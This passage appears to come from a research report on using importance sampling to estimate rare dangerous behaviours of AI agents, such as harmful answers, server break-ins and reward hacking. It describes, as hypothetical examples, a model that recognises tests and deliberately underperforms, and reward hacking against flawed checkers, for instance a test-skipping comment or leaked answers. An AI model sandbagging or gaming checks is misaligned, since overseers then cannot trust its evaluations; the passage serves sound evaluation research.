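In a second test, Angell and colleagues estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer fault. They also estimated the risk of 25 rewordings of each harmful query, then checked the riskiest ones by plain sampling. Within 100 samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the queries checked when they had their original wording and to 61% when they had their riskiest rewording.

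The main comparison can't confirm very small estimates, because the researchers left out queries that produced no harmful answer in the 10,000 plain samples. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is far too small to check by plain sampling.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. Angell and colleagues suggest developing proposal distributions that need only prefilled text and token probabilities. They tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, because longer outputs would have taken too much computation.

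### Getting the first successes

If none of the initial runs succeeds, the weighted log-likelihood is zero for every setting, so the settings cannot be fitted. Angell and colleagues could start with random settings because steering made harmful answers common enough. The training method of Deng and colleagues has a similar limitation. It uses the first 5–45% of one of the model's own successful attempts as a hint, so it only works on questions the model has already solved at least once.

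For a hard agent task, an expert can supply the first successes. If the picks among acceptable continuations are random, each completed run has the weight Π K/N. These weights give the right average for success, and the same proof holds for any other quantity computed from the run, including s(τ) log q_v(τ). The evaluator can therefore fit the settings of a hint to the expert's runs, then run the agent many more times with the hint and without the expert. The fit will favour routes that the expert accepted, since the sample contains only those routes.

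These first weights needn't be exact. If the expert typed some of the commands, the evaluator may know only a lower bound on each weight, but can still use the bounds for fitting. Errors at this stage make the final estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the fitted help leaves every route to success possible.

### Training a proposal without any successes

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, can start without any successes. It gradually changes the weights of a copy of the model to increase a surrogate, a quantity that varies smoothly with those weights and tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a certain token appears, the surrogate is the token's average log-probability, as in the test of exponential tilting. The log-probability can guide the training even if the token never appears.

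The surrogate doesn't have to match the event exactly. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that obtains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive command. If the surrogate checks only for the command, training also favors runs in which the agent lacks the permissions, and these waste samples because they don't count as the event. A surrogate that misses some of the ways the event can happen is worse, because training may make those runs less likely and their weights very large.

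Increasing the surrogate alone would soon produce a copy that reaches the event in only a few ways. The training therefore includes a penalty for moving the copy's token probabilities away from the original model's. To decide how strong the penalty should be, Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is the number of equally weighted samples that a set of unequal weights is worth. Ten equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If nine weights are 0.001 and the tenth is 0.1, it is only 1.2.

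After each batch of 128 texts, they calculate the ratio of the effective sample size to the number of texts. They strengthen the penalty if this ratio is below a target and weaken it if the ratio is above. At first, they calculate the ratio over the whole batch, with a target of 0.5%. Once at least 10% of the texts contain the event, they calculate it over only those texts, with a target of 10%.

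Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For 246 of the events, a particular token had to appear in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Another 63 involved a classifier's profanity score, and ten required three given words.

To measure the true probability for a token, they generated about a million texts from the original model. In each text, they added up the probabilities that the model gave to the token at every position until it first appeared, then averaged these sums over all the texts. Even texts without the token contribute to this average, so a million texts were enough to measure a probability of one in a billion to within about 1%.

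The next table covers events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. It shows what each method needed to bring 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. The figures are averages over ten events per length. The computing time for Iterative Unalignment includes training.

| Length of text | Plain samples | Weighted samples | Time, plain sampling | Time, Iterative Unalignment | Saving in time |
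|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 | 5 days | 4 minutes | 1,750-fold |
| 30 tokens | 77 million | 255 | 12 days | 11 minutes | 1,660-fold |
| 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 | 25 days | 37 minutes | 949-fold |

For these events, the speedup stayed above 800-fold at every level of accuracy shown. It is smaller for more common events because training takes as long as generating tens of thousands of plain samples. For one sequence of words with a probability of 0.26%, Iterative Unalignment took about sixty times as long as plain sampling.

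The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples after training, the typical 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 Small events with probability below 10⁻⁷ was 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. Errors were generally larger for Gemma-2.

These events also had unusually good surrogates, since the probability of a token is a direct guide to whether it will appear. When Yang and colleagues used a copy trained for one token to estimate events that also involved other tokens, the error grew with the mismatch. An evaluator would have to devise a surrogate for breaking into a server, and might easily leave out some ways of doing it.

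### Comparison with the cross-entropy method

Yang and colleagues also tried several versions of the cross-entropy method on the token events, using the surrogate as the score. In the standard version, they fitted the copy to the highest-scoring 15% of texts in each round, using importance weights. After 300 rounds, a token with a true probability of 1 in 87,000 appeared once in 64,000 new texts, about as often as the original model would have written it. When they left out the importance weights, the copy concentrated on the high-scoring texts it had already seen, and its estimates were far too low.

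A search over steering vectors worked better. In each round, the search drew 128 random vectors, generated one text with each, and moved towards the average of the best-scoring 30% of vectors. For ten-token texts, it needed far fewer samples than plain sampling at some levels of accuracy, but it gave no measurable advantage for 50-token texts.

Iterative Unalignment used the same surrogate, so its better results can't be due to the score. It also used the surrogate's gradient, which shows how to change the copy's weights to make the token more likely at each position. The cross-entropy versions could only reinforce texts or vectors that had happened to score well. Yang and colleagues left the method of Angell and colleagues out of the comparison because it needs examples of the event.

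### How a fit can lose routes

Fitting to a small number of successes can narrow the proposal to the routes already seen. If q_v could be any distribution, maximizing the weighted log-likelihood would give one that produces only the successful runs in the sample, in proportion to their weights. Every new run would then repeat one of those runs, and the estimate would average to the sum of their probabilities under p. This is a lower bound as tiny as the one a few golden solutions provide. With only a dozen successes, it is therefore safer to fit a few settings, such as hint shares and a withdrawal point, than to retrain the model.

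A fit with few settings can still lose a route. In the example with three hints, suppose hint 3's true success rate is 5%. The chance that none of its 20 runs succeeds is then 36%. If that happened, its new share would be zero, so later rounds would never use it, and their estimates would average 0.00024 instead of 0.0003. The effective sample size would not show the loss, because the remaining weights are more equal without the missing route.

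The evaluator can slow this narrowing by moving only part of the way to the new settings. Yang and colleagues took the midpoint between the old and new values in their search over steering vectors. With this rule, the share of hint 3 would fall from 33% to 17% after a round without successes, and a later success could raise it again. Keeping a fixed share of unaided runs also prevents any route from disappearing completely.

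### Why the final estimate needs fresh runs

Using the same runs to choose the settings and to estimate μ can bias the result. Suppose an evaluator tries ten settings with 20 runs each, then reports the estimate from the setting with the most equal weights. Suppose that under every setting, half of μ comes from a route that the assisted agent takes only once in 20 runs, and that the other successes all have the same weight. A set of 20 runs has a 36% chance of missing the rarer route, which makes its weights equal. There is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten sets misses it, so the evaluator will almost always choose such a set and report, on average, about half the true rate.

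Fresh runs remove this bias because they can't have influenced the choice of settings. Once the evaluator has fixed the settings, estimates from the new runs average to μ even if the fit was poor, as long as the settings cover every route. In their network example, de Boer and colleagues drew a hundred times as many samples for the final estimate as for each round of fitting.

The evaluator can still use the earlier runs by averaging each round's estimate with the final one. Each estimate is unbiased if the evaluator weights that round's runs by the settings used in that round. The evaluator must decide in advance how many rounds to carry out and how much each will count.

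## When token probabilities give the correct weights

The token probabilities that a model's software reports can differ from the probabilities the agent samples from, with or without expert help. Small differences at each token can change the importance weight of a long run by many orders of magnitude.

### Temperature and truncation

The software that runs a model usually adjusts its token probabilities before sampling. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95. After truncation, the software rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens, as *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed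 Speculative Decoding* (2025) explains, and never draws the others.

The evaluator needs the probabilities from after these adjustments, but vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, returns log-probabilities from before them by default. Its "processed" setting returns the values after temperature and truncation. The default values are correct if the temperature is 1 and the software makes no other adjustment. For this reason, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose temperature 1 without top-p in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* when they compared the probabilities that two programs gave to the same text. They had tested the model's accuracy at its recommended settings, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p threshold of 0.95.

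At temperatures other than 1, token probabilities that haven't been adjusted for temperature can give badly wrong weights. Suppose the agent chooses between two commands, and the useful one has an unadjusted probability of 0.1 without the hint and 0.5 with it, a ratio of 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the unaided agent writes the useful command with probability 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.012. The assisted agent still writes it half the time, so the correct ratio is 0.024. Using the unadjusted probabilities makes the weight about 8 times too large after one such decision and about 37,000 times too large after five.

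Truncation has opposite consequences for the two policies. In the next table, an agent chooses among four single-token commands, and the top-p threshold is 0.95 whether the agent is unaided or assisted.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before truncation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Unaided, after truncation | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0 |
| With the hint, before truncation | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
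| With the hint, after truncation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio if only the unaided agent is truncated | 0.64 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 0 |

Truncation removes command D from the unaided policy. If an assisted run uses D and succeeds, its weight is zero, which is correct because the agent under evaluation can never write D. But truncation also removes B and C from the assisted policy, because the hint raises the probability of A so much that A alone passes the threshold. If all the commands are equally likely to lead to success, the estimate is then 39% too low, even though both agents had the same settings.

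The evaluator can avoid this loss of coverage by sampling the assisted runs without truncation and applying truncation only in the numerator of the weights, though this makes the weights less equal. Mixing the unaided model into the proposal at each token, as Angell and colleagues do, also ensures that any run the unaided model could produce can be sampled.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model from DeepSeek, describes another solution, used in training. The developers record which tokens survived truncation when the model wrote the text, then restrict the model they are training to the same tokens. This would be wrong for estimating μ. In the example, it would restrict the unaided agent to A and give every run a ratio of 1, so the result would estimate the success rate of an agent that always chooses A.

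### Hidden reasoning, sub-agents and summaries

The weight must also include factors for tokens that don't appear in the final transcript. These can be reasoning that the developer hides from users, the output of sub-agents (further copies of the model with their own contexts), or earlier work that the agent replaced with a summary when its context filled up.

Evaluators can easily forget to include the agent's summaries when they compute the weights. Suppose a hint names the backup folder, and the agent's summary includes a note to check it. The agent writes this note with probability 0.5 if it has the hint and 0.001 if it doesn't, so the note's ratio is 0.002. Once the note is in the summary, the agent will open the folder with or without the hint, so the later commands have ratios close to 1. Leaving out the summary therefore makes the estimate 500 times too high.

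A sub-agent whose context contains no part of the hint is an exception. Given the main agent's message, the probability that the sub-agent writes a given text is the same in assisted and unaided runs, so the probability ratios for its text are exactly 1. The evaluator still has to score the main agent's message.

The evaluator also has to score each token using the context the model had at that point in the run. DeepSeek-V3.2 drops its earlier reasoning from the context when a new user message arrives, but keeps it while only tool outputs arrive. Some scaffolds, such as Roo Code and Terminus, send tool outputs as user messages, so the model may lose its reasoning after every command. Scoring the complete transcript in one pass would then include reasoning the model no longer had, so the evaluator has to rebuild the context turn by turn.

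An expert's message can cause the same problem. If it arrives as a user message, the assisted agent loses its earlier reasoning, which the unaided agent would have kept. The evaluator therefore has to remove the message and restore the reasoning before computing the numerator.

How much of this an evaluator can do depends on the interface:

| What the interface provides | What the evaluator can compute |
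|---|---|
| Text only | No token ratios, but K/N weights for expert choice |
| Probabilities of the tokens the model writes | The denominator |
| Also probabilities for text that the user supplies | Full weights for hints and prefilled text, if all the tokens are visible |
| The model itself | Also full weights for steered and fine-tuned copies |

The unaided agent didn't write the run, so computing the numerator requires an interface that reports probabilities for supplied text, not only for newly written tokens. If the interface hides the reasoning, the evaluator can't compute the probability of the visible text, which is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it.

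*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading commercial models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 are mostly available only through interfaces that don't reveal full log-probabilities. The models' developers can compute the weights internally, but outside evaluators generally need special access. With an open model, an evaluator can use vLLM to get the log-probability of each token in a supplied text.

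Even then, the evaluator needs to check that the probabilities account for temperature. According to an answer on vLLM's forum, *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*, vLLM at that time scored supplied text only without applying temperature. The evaluator can apply it separately, but needs the scores of all possible tokens at each position because the adjusted probabilities must add up to 1.

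### Tokenisation and text typed by a person

A model can write the same text as different sequences of tokens. For example, it might write "backups" as one token, or as "back" followed by "ups", and these are two different trajectories. A tokeniser, the program that converts text into tokens, always splits a given text the same way, but a model that draws tokens at random sometimes splits it differently.

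Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, warn that converting tokens to text and back can therefore change the token sequence, so they save the tokens themselves. An evaluator who saves only the text can make a large error even if unusual splits are rare, as this example shows.

| | "backups" | "back" + "ups" | Either |
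|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the hint | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Probability with the hint | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Correct ratio | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
| Ratio if the numerator uses the tokeniser's split | 0.02 | 1.98 | |

Suppose the denominator is calculated from the tokens the assisted agent drew, but the numerator is calculated from the saved text, which the tokeniser always converts to the single token. The word then contributes 0.495 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 1.98 = 0.0198 on average, instead of the correct 0.01. The estimate nearly doubles even though the model splits the word only 1% of the time, and each additional word like this in a run would nearly double it again.

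If a person typed the text, there are no sampled tokens to save. The evaluator can score the tokeniser's split, which gives a lower bound on the text's probability because it leaves out the other splits. The bound is usually close, but it may be less so when a prefilled passage ends in a space. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the passage may end with a token that the model would hardly ever write there.

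The markers that end a message are tokens too. If an expert stops the agent partway through a message and runs the command it has written so far, the weight's numerator must include the probability that the unaided agent would have ended its message at that point.

Typed text can also contain tokens the unaided agent could never produce. If the unaided policy uses top-p truncation, one token outside the permitted set gives the whole passage a probability of zero. If each token a person types has a 3% chance of being outside the set, a 500-token solution has about one chance in 4 million of getting a probability above zero. The zero is correct for that exact text, but it doesn't measure the agent's chance of solving the task in other ways.

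Even without truncation, an unfamiliar style lowers the probability of typed text. Suppose a model gives each token of its own phrasing a probability of 0.8 and each token of a person's phrasing 0.4. If both versions describe the same plan in 200 tokens, the person's is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, times less probable. An expert can avoid most of this penalty by sending the idea as a message and letting the agent write the command. The weight then depends on how much the message changed the agent's choices, not on the expert's writing style.

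### Help that changes the environment

The tools' probabilities cancel only if, as Tong and colleagues assume, the environment follows the same rules under both policies. If help changes how the environment responds, the weight keeps an extra factor for each tool response:

w(τ) = Π [model ratio] × Π Tₚ(oₜ | Hₜ, aₜ) / T_q(oₜ | Hₜ, aₜ),

where Tₚ gives the probabilities of the tools' responses in unaided runs and T_q gives them in assisted runs.

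Suppose a program fails its tests because of an error in a configuration file. If an expert tells the agent which line to check and the agent corrects it, the tests give the same result as they would after that correction in an unaided run, so the token ratios give the correct weight. But if the expert corrects the file directly, the tests pass without the agent fixing anything. That result would have zero probability in an unaided run, so the assisted run should have zero weight, but token ratios alone would give it a positive weight.

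The same problem arises if an expert answers in place of a tool. When the agent searches the web and the expert replies with instructions, Tₚ is the probability that the real search engine would have returned the same text, which is practically zero. If a person's replies are part of the task, as when an agent deals with a customer, their probabilities cancel as long as the person behaves the same way in assisted and unassisted runs.

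Allowing extra turns also changes the environment. Suppose unaided runs end after 100 turns, but assisted runs can last 200. A success on turn 150 should count as zero because an unaided run would have ended by then. A success on turn 80 keeps its usual weight. If the prompt mentions the limit, the evaluator has to change the stated limit back to 100 before computing the numerator of the weight.

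The time an expert takes to respond can also change the environment. Suppose the agent starts a program that guesses passwords in the background, and the expert then takes ten minutes to write a message. By the agent's next turn, the program may have found a password that it would not have found in an unaided run, where turns are only seconds apart. Pausing the whole environment until the expert responds would prevent this.

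If the evaluator knows how the help changed the probabilities of the tools' responses, they can multiply the weight by the ratio of the unaided probability to the assisted one. For example, if a server is online in half of unaided runs and the evaluator keeps it online in every assisted run, the weight of each successful run that depends on it is multiplied by 0.5/1 = 0.5. The evaluator can instead make the change part of the task, for instance by giving the unaided agent the corrected file, but the estimate then describes an easier task.

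### Rounding errors that multiply

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and so does adding another 0.003 to the result. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078.

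A language model computes a great many such sums. Providers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of randomness when a user submits the same prompt repeatedly. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from a model's attention calculation, where the number of parts a sum is split into depends on the batch size.

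These differences can change which token is the most probable. According to *The Unseen Variable*, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model for 1,000 replies to the same prompt at temperature 0 and got 80 different ones. With software that fixes the order of addition, all 1,000 were identical. An evaluator who treats a temperature-0 agent as fully predictable would give zero weight to some runs that the unaided agent does produce.

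The probabilities vary noticeably even when the same program computes them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were tested on mathematics problems in BF16, the probability of the top token varied with a standard deviation of about 0.003 to 0.006.

The difference can be larger between two programs, such as one that generates text and one that trains the model. One reason is that a model generates tokens one at a time but can score a finished text all at once, which involves different calculations. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences for Qwen3-1.7B that are small on average but sometimes reach nearly 1 nat. A difference of 1 nat, or 1 in the natural logarithm, means that one probability is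 about 2.7 times the other.

Li and colleagues measured an average difference of about 0.02 nats per token when the program that generated the text stored its numbers in 8 bits. Over long responses, this added up to 8.9 nats, enough to change a weight by a factor of about 7,300. With BF16 in both programs, the difference was below 0.001 nats per token.

The next table shows how an average error that always goes in the same direction grows over a run of 10,000 tokens.

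| Average error per token (nats) | Total error (nats) | Factor by which the weight is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |

To keep the weight within a factor of two of its correct value over 10,000 tokens, the average error must stay below 0.00007 nats per token. Independent errors that are as often positive as negative change the weight much less because they mostly cancel. If their standard deviation is 0.001 nats, their total over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.1 nats.

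The errors tend to go in one direction when the denominator comes from the program that wrote the run and the numerator comes from another program. The first program writes a token more often when its own rounding raises that token's probability, so the second program tends to give the tokens in the run lower probabilities. Most weights are then too small. A few very large weights make up for this on average, so the estimate is unbiased for an agent running on the second program, but an ordinary sample may contain none of them.

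If the second program computes both the numerator and the denominator, many of their errors cancel. But the denominator is then no longer exactly the probability with which the run was sampled, so the estimate can be biased.

### Which models have the largest mismatches

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A rounding error can change which subnetworks a token goes through, and so change the result by much more than the error itself. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found differences close to rounding error in an ordinary model, but occasional very large ones in a mixture of experts.

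They also showed that the same disturbance matters more for uncertain tokens. If one program gives a token probability P and the ratio of the two programs' probabilities is k, then

k − 1 = (1 − P)(e^ε − 1),

where ε is the difference in the token's log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), between the programs. With ε = 0.1, the ratio is wrong by about 0.1% for a token with probability 0.99 and by about 5% for one with probability 0.5. The errors are therefore largest where the agent could easily have written something else, and those tokens often decide which route it takes.

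To reduce the mismatch in training, DeepSeek records which subnetworks the model used to write each token and uses the same ones when scoring it. An evaluator could do the same for the denominator. The numerator needs its own choice of subnetworks because the model reads a different context without the hint.

### Reducing and checking the error

A more precise number format reduces the difference between two programs' token probabilities. Qi and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16, which also uses 16 bits but spaces numbers near 1 eight times more closely. The difference between their two programs grew with response length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

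Making the programs do their calculations in the same way can remove the difference. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes software that gave every token exactly the same probability in vLLM, which split the model's calculations across four graphics processors, and in a training program that did not split them this way. The test used Qwen3-8B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model.

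Withdrawing the hint early also limits the error, because the evaluator doesn't need to compute the later ratios. If the agent has the hint for only the first 500 tokens of a 10,000-token run, an error of 0.001 nats per token changes the weight by a factor of 1.6. If the evaluator computes every ratio, the same error per token changes it by a factor of 22,000.

The model must also stay the same between writing the tokens and scoring them. Li and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3-1.7B during training, and after 11 training steps the average log-ratio between the new version and the original was already −0.15 nats per token. At that rate, the total over 10,000 tokens would be −1,500 nats. An evaluator who uses a commercial model therefore needs to know that the provider hasn't updated it between the run and the scoring.

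The evaluator can test the calculation by treating unaided runs as assisted runs with an empty hint. Then p and q are identical, so every weight should be 1. Any other weight indicates a problem, such as a changed model version, a different tokenisation or a rounding mismatch. The test can't detect errors that affect the numerator and denominator equally, such as using unadjusted probabilities for both. It also can't detect changes the expert makes to the environment.

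### What correct weights measure

Even with perfect weights, μ applies only to the set-up under test, and rewording the prompt can change μ greatly. Angell and colleagues therefore also used their estimates for a set of queries to predict the average and worst-case risk on queries outside the set.

The evaluator can use the same assisted runs to estimate success rates for more than one unaided policy. For a different prompt, the evaluator computes new numerators for the weights with that prompt and keeps the old denominators. This works as long as the assisted runs cover the routes that the agent would take with the new prompt.

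The line between helping an agent and prompting it better is not always clear. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs with a hint, 30% is also its unaided success rate under a prompt that includes the hint. That rate has little practical meaning if the hint is a password that only the evaluator knows. But any user could add general advice to the prompt, such as "look for backups before trying to guess a password", and for a hint like that, the 30% rate may be more relevant than a correctly reweighted estimate of 0.1%.

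A model that withholds effort creates a similar gap. Suppose a model completes a task in half of its runs when it tries, but in 99.9% of tests it recognises the test and deliberately fails. Its success rate in tests is then 0.05%. A hint that persuades it to try may raise this to 50%, and correct weights will bring the estimate back down to 0.05%. That estimate is correct for the model's behaviour in tests, but in real use the model would succeed half the time if it didn't think it was being tested.

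The individual token ratios could help distinguish a model that lacks the skill from one that withholds effort. If the model lacks the skill, low ratios should appear at the difficult steps of the task. If it withholds effort, most of the reduction in the weight might come from a few reasoning tokens where it decides whether to try.

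## Long runs and missed routes to success

Correct weights make the estimate right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but an evaluator usually does the experiment only once, and a single estimate can be far from that average. If the assisted agent rarely takes the routes by which the unaided agent usually succeeds, nearly every experiment gives an estimate that is too low, and a very rare one gives an enormous estimate that brings the average up to the true rate. This is more likely with long runs, because small differences between the assisted and unaided agents add up.

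### How many assisted runs are enough

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on how far the assisted policy q is from the zero-variance proposal q*. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, measure this distance with D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the cross-entropy method tries to minimise. They prove that an accurate estimate takes roughly e^D runs. With many more runs, the estimate is probably close to μ, and with many fewer it is probably too low. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the error is in this direction because the large weights that make up most of the total have not yet appeared in a small sample.

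D is the average of log(q*/q) over the unaided agent's successes, where q*/q equals w/μ, so

D = log(1/μ) + (average of log w over the unaided agent's successes).

Without help, every weight is 1 and the second term is zero, so e^D is 1/μ, the number of plain samples that yield one success on average. Help reduces D only if it raises the average log probability of the unaided agent's successful runs. Help that produces many successes of another kind can raise D above log(1/μ), and the evaluator would then do better without help.

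The e^D rule is accurate only if log(q*/q) is similar for most of the unaided agent's successes. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact condition for the limit in which unaided success becomes ever rarer. The number of runs has to be much larger than q*(τ)/q(τ) for practically every successful run τ of the unaided agent, not just for an average one. The paper also shows that the assisted success rate is at least e^−D, so if only one assisted run in a thousand succeeds, D is at least 6.9 nats. But an assisted agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs may still be very far from q*.

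### What each token adds

The divergence is a sum over tokens, so it tends to grow with the length of the run. Suppose the gap between q* and q averages 0.01 nats per token. A gap this small arises at a token where an ideally assisted agent chooses between two words with equal probability and the actual assisted agent picks the first one about 57% of the time. Over 10,000 tokens, the gap adds up to 100 nats, which corresponds to e^100, or about 10⁴³, runs.

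This help makes the problem far worse, because an agent that succeeds once in a million runs needs only about a million unaided runs to show a success. The hint may work perfectly at the decisions that matter, but the loss comes from thousands of irrelevant ones, such as how the agent phrases its reasoning or which of two harmless commands it tries first. Angell et al. and Yang et al. achieved their large savings on much shorter outputs, which were at most 50 tokens long in Yang et al.

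Withdrawing the help early limits the divergence, because the wording of the rest of the run then adds nothing. But the agent may now fail, and this has a cost too. If V is the success-to-go at the point of withdrawal, then

D = (divergence while the help lasts) + (average of log(1/V)),

where the average is again over the unaided agent's successes. The next table applies this to an agent with an unaided success rate of one in a million and a gap of 0.01 nats per token while the help lasts. The values of V are invented for illustration, and for simplicity V is the same in all successful runs.

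| Tokens written with help | Divergence while the help lasts | Success-to-go afterwards | Total divergence | Runs needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 7.9 | 2,700 |
| 300 | 3 | 1 in 50 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 12.3 | 220,000 |
| 10,000 (whole run) | 100 | | 100 | 10⁴³ |

Withdrawing the hint after 300 tokens is the best of these options, although the agent then fails in most runs. An evaluator who judged the help by how often the agent succeeded would keep the hint much longer.

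Withdrawing the hint early doesn't work if the hardest decision comes late. The evaluator can instead let the agent start alone, give it the hint shortly before that decision and delete the hint shortly afterwards. Random picks by an expert also avoid the variation that wording adds, because the unaided agent writes every continuation, provided the expert accepts good steps however the agent words them. The variation in the K/N factors still grows with the number of steps at which the expert has to choose, but not with the number of tokens.

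### An example with two routes

Suppose an agent can break into a server either through a flaw in its website (route A) or through a shared folder with the wrong permissions (route B). Unaided, it succeeds by route A once in a million runs and by route B nine times in a million. The expert knows about the website flaw and writes a hint that explains it.

| | Route A | Route B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
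| Unaided probability | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 0.00001 |
| Probability with the hint | 0.9 | 0.00001 | about 0.9 |
| Weight of a success | 0.0000011 | 0.9 | |
| Average contribution to the estimate | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 0.00001 |

The hint doesn't reduce the probability of route B, and the estimate is unbiased, but no single experiment of 100 assisted runs gives a useful answer. About 90 of the runs succeed by route A, and the chance that even one takes route B is 0.1%. In 999 out of 1,000 such experiments, the estimated success rate is therefore about one in a million, ten times too low. In the remaining one, a single success by route B raises the estimate to 0.009, 900 times too high.

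Adding runs helps only once the sample includes route B several times. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 8 million assisted runs, compared with 10 million under plain sampling. The hint therefore reduces the number of runs needed by less than a fifth, even though it raises the success rate from one in 100,000 to 90%.

The e^D rule is also too optimistic here. The divergence is about 10 nats, so the rule gives 23,000 runs, but that many runs have only a 21% chance of including route B at all. D averages over both routes, combining a small ratio for route A with a very large one for route B. The condition of Beh and colleagues depends only on route B, where q*/q is 90,000, so the evaluator needs many times 90,000 runs.

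### Why the effective sample size gives no warning

In the typical experiment, all 90 successes have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 90, the highest possible value. The calculated standard error is about 3% of the estimate. If the evaluator also scores the failed runs, the weights of all hundred runs average about 1, as they should. The effective sample size falls from about 90 to about 1 only when a success by route B turns up. A low value reliably indicates a problem, but the evaluator sees a high value both when the help is excellent and when it has missed most of the successes.

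Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, whose effective sample size can stay high while routes missing from the sample make the true variance arbitrarily large.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, whatever tolerance an evaluator chooses, the estimated variance will very probably fall below it within a certain number of runs. That number is the same for easy and hard problems, so a small estimated variance can't show that the estimate has converged. Their upper limit on the number is astronomically large, so the proof alone doesn't show that this is a problem in practice, but they also found the estimated error misleading at realistic sample sizes in a simple coin-tossing example.

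They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the sum of all weights against a threshold, such as 1%. In the two-route example, the share is 1.1% after a hundred runs and falls below 1% after a few more. They also give a counterexample to this check, in which the proposal draws from a million outcomes with equal probability, but one of those outcomes has half of the total probability under the target distribution. A few thousand samples will almost certainly miss that outcome. The weights are then all equal and the largest share is tiny, but the estimate is half of the true value.

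Squared relative error can also hide the problem, because it is at most 1 for an estimate that is too low, even one a million times too low, but 81 for an estimate ten times too high. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a token with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰ had the worst estimates of all the tokens shown, yet the largest improvement over plain sampling when measured by squared error. They therefore measured error in orders of magnitude.

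Importance sampling can fail when an event can happen in more than one way. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed examples of such events in which a standard way of choosing the proposal gives a variance that grows as the event becomes rarer, or is even infinite. They solved the problem by giving explicit weight to the less likely ways the event can happen.

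*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) gives a simple example in which a program draws letters at random from an alphabet of four, and the rare event is that some letter makes up at least half of the sample. With a proposal that favours one letter, the estimate settles at a quarter of the true probability, with a small reported error. With a mixture of four proposals, each favouring a different letter, the estimate stays within 2% of the true value.

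An evaluator can do the same with a mixture of hints, but has to know which routes to include. Adding some unaided runs to the mixture limits the weight that route B can have, but doesn't make it appear more often. Reading the failed unaided runs may be more informative. If the agent looks through shared folders in 60 of 100 unaided runs and never examines the website, a hint about the website probably misses the agent's main route.

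### EleutherAI's experiment with prefilled reasoning

In 2026 the research group EleutherAI tested importance sampling on a model whose true rate they could measure. They wanted to detect reward hacking, which is when a model satisfies the program that checks its work without doing the task. If importance sampling could measure reward hacking early in training, while it was still rare, developers could react before it became common.

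The researchers used a library called djinn to generate 1,200 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem has a flawed checker and a sound one, and a solution counts as an exploit if it passes only the flawed one. One flawed checker skips all its tests if the code contains a certain comment. Another leaks the expected answer to any program that accepts an extra argument. Every problem statement contained enough information to find the flaw in both assisted and unaided runs.

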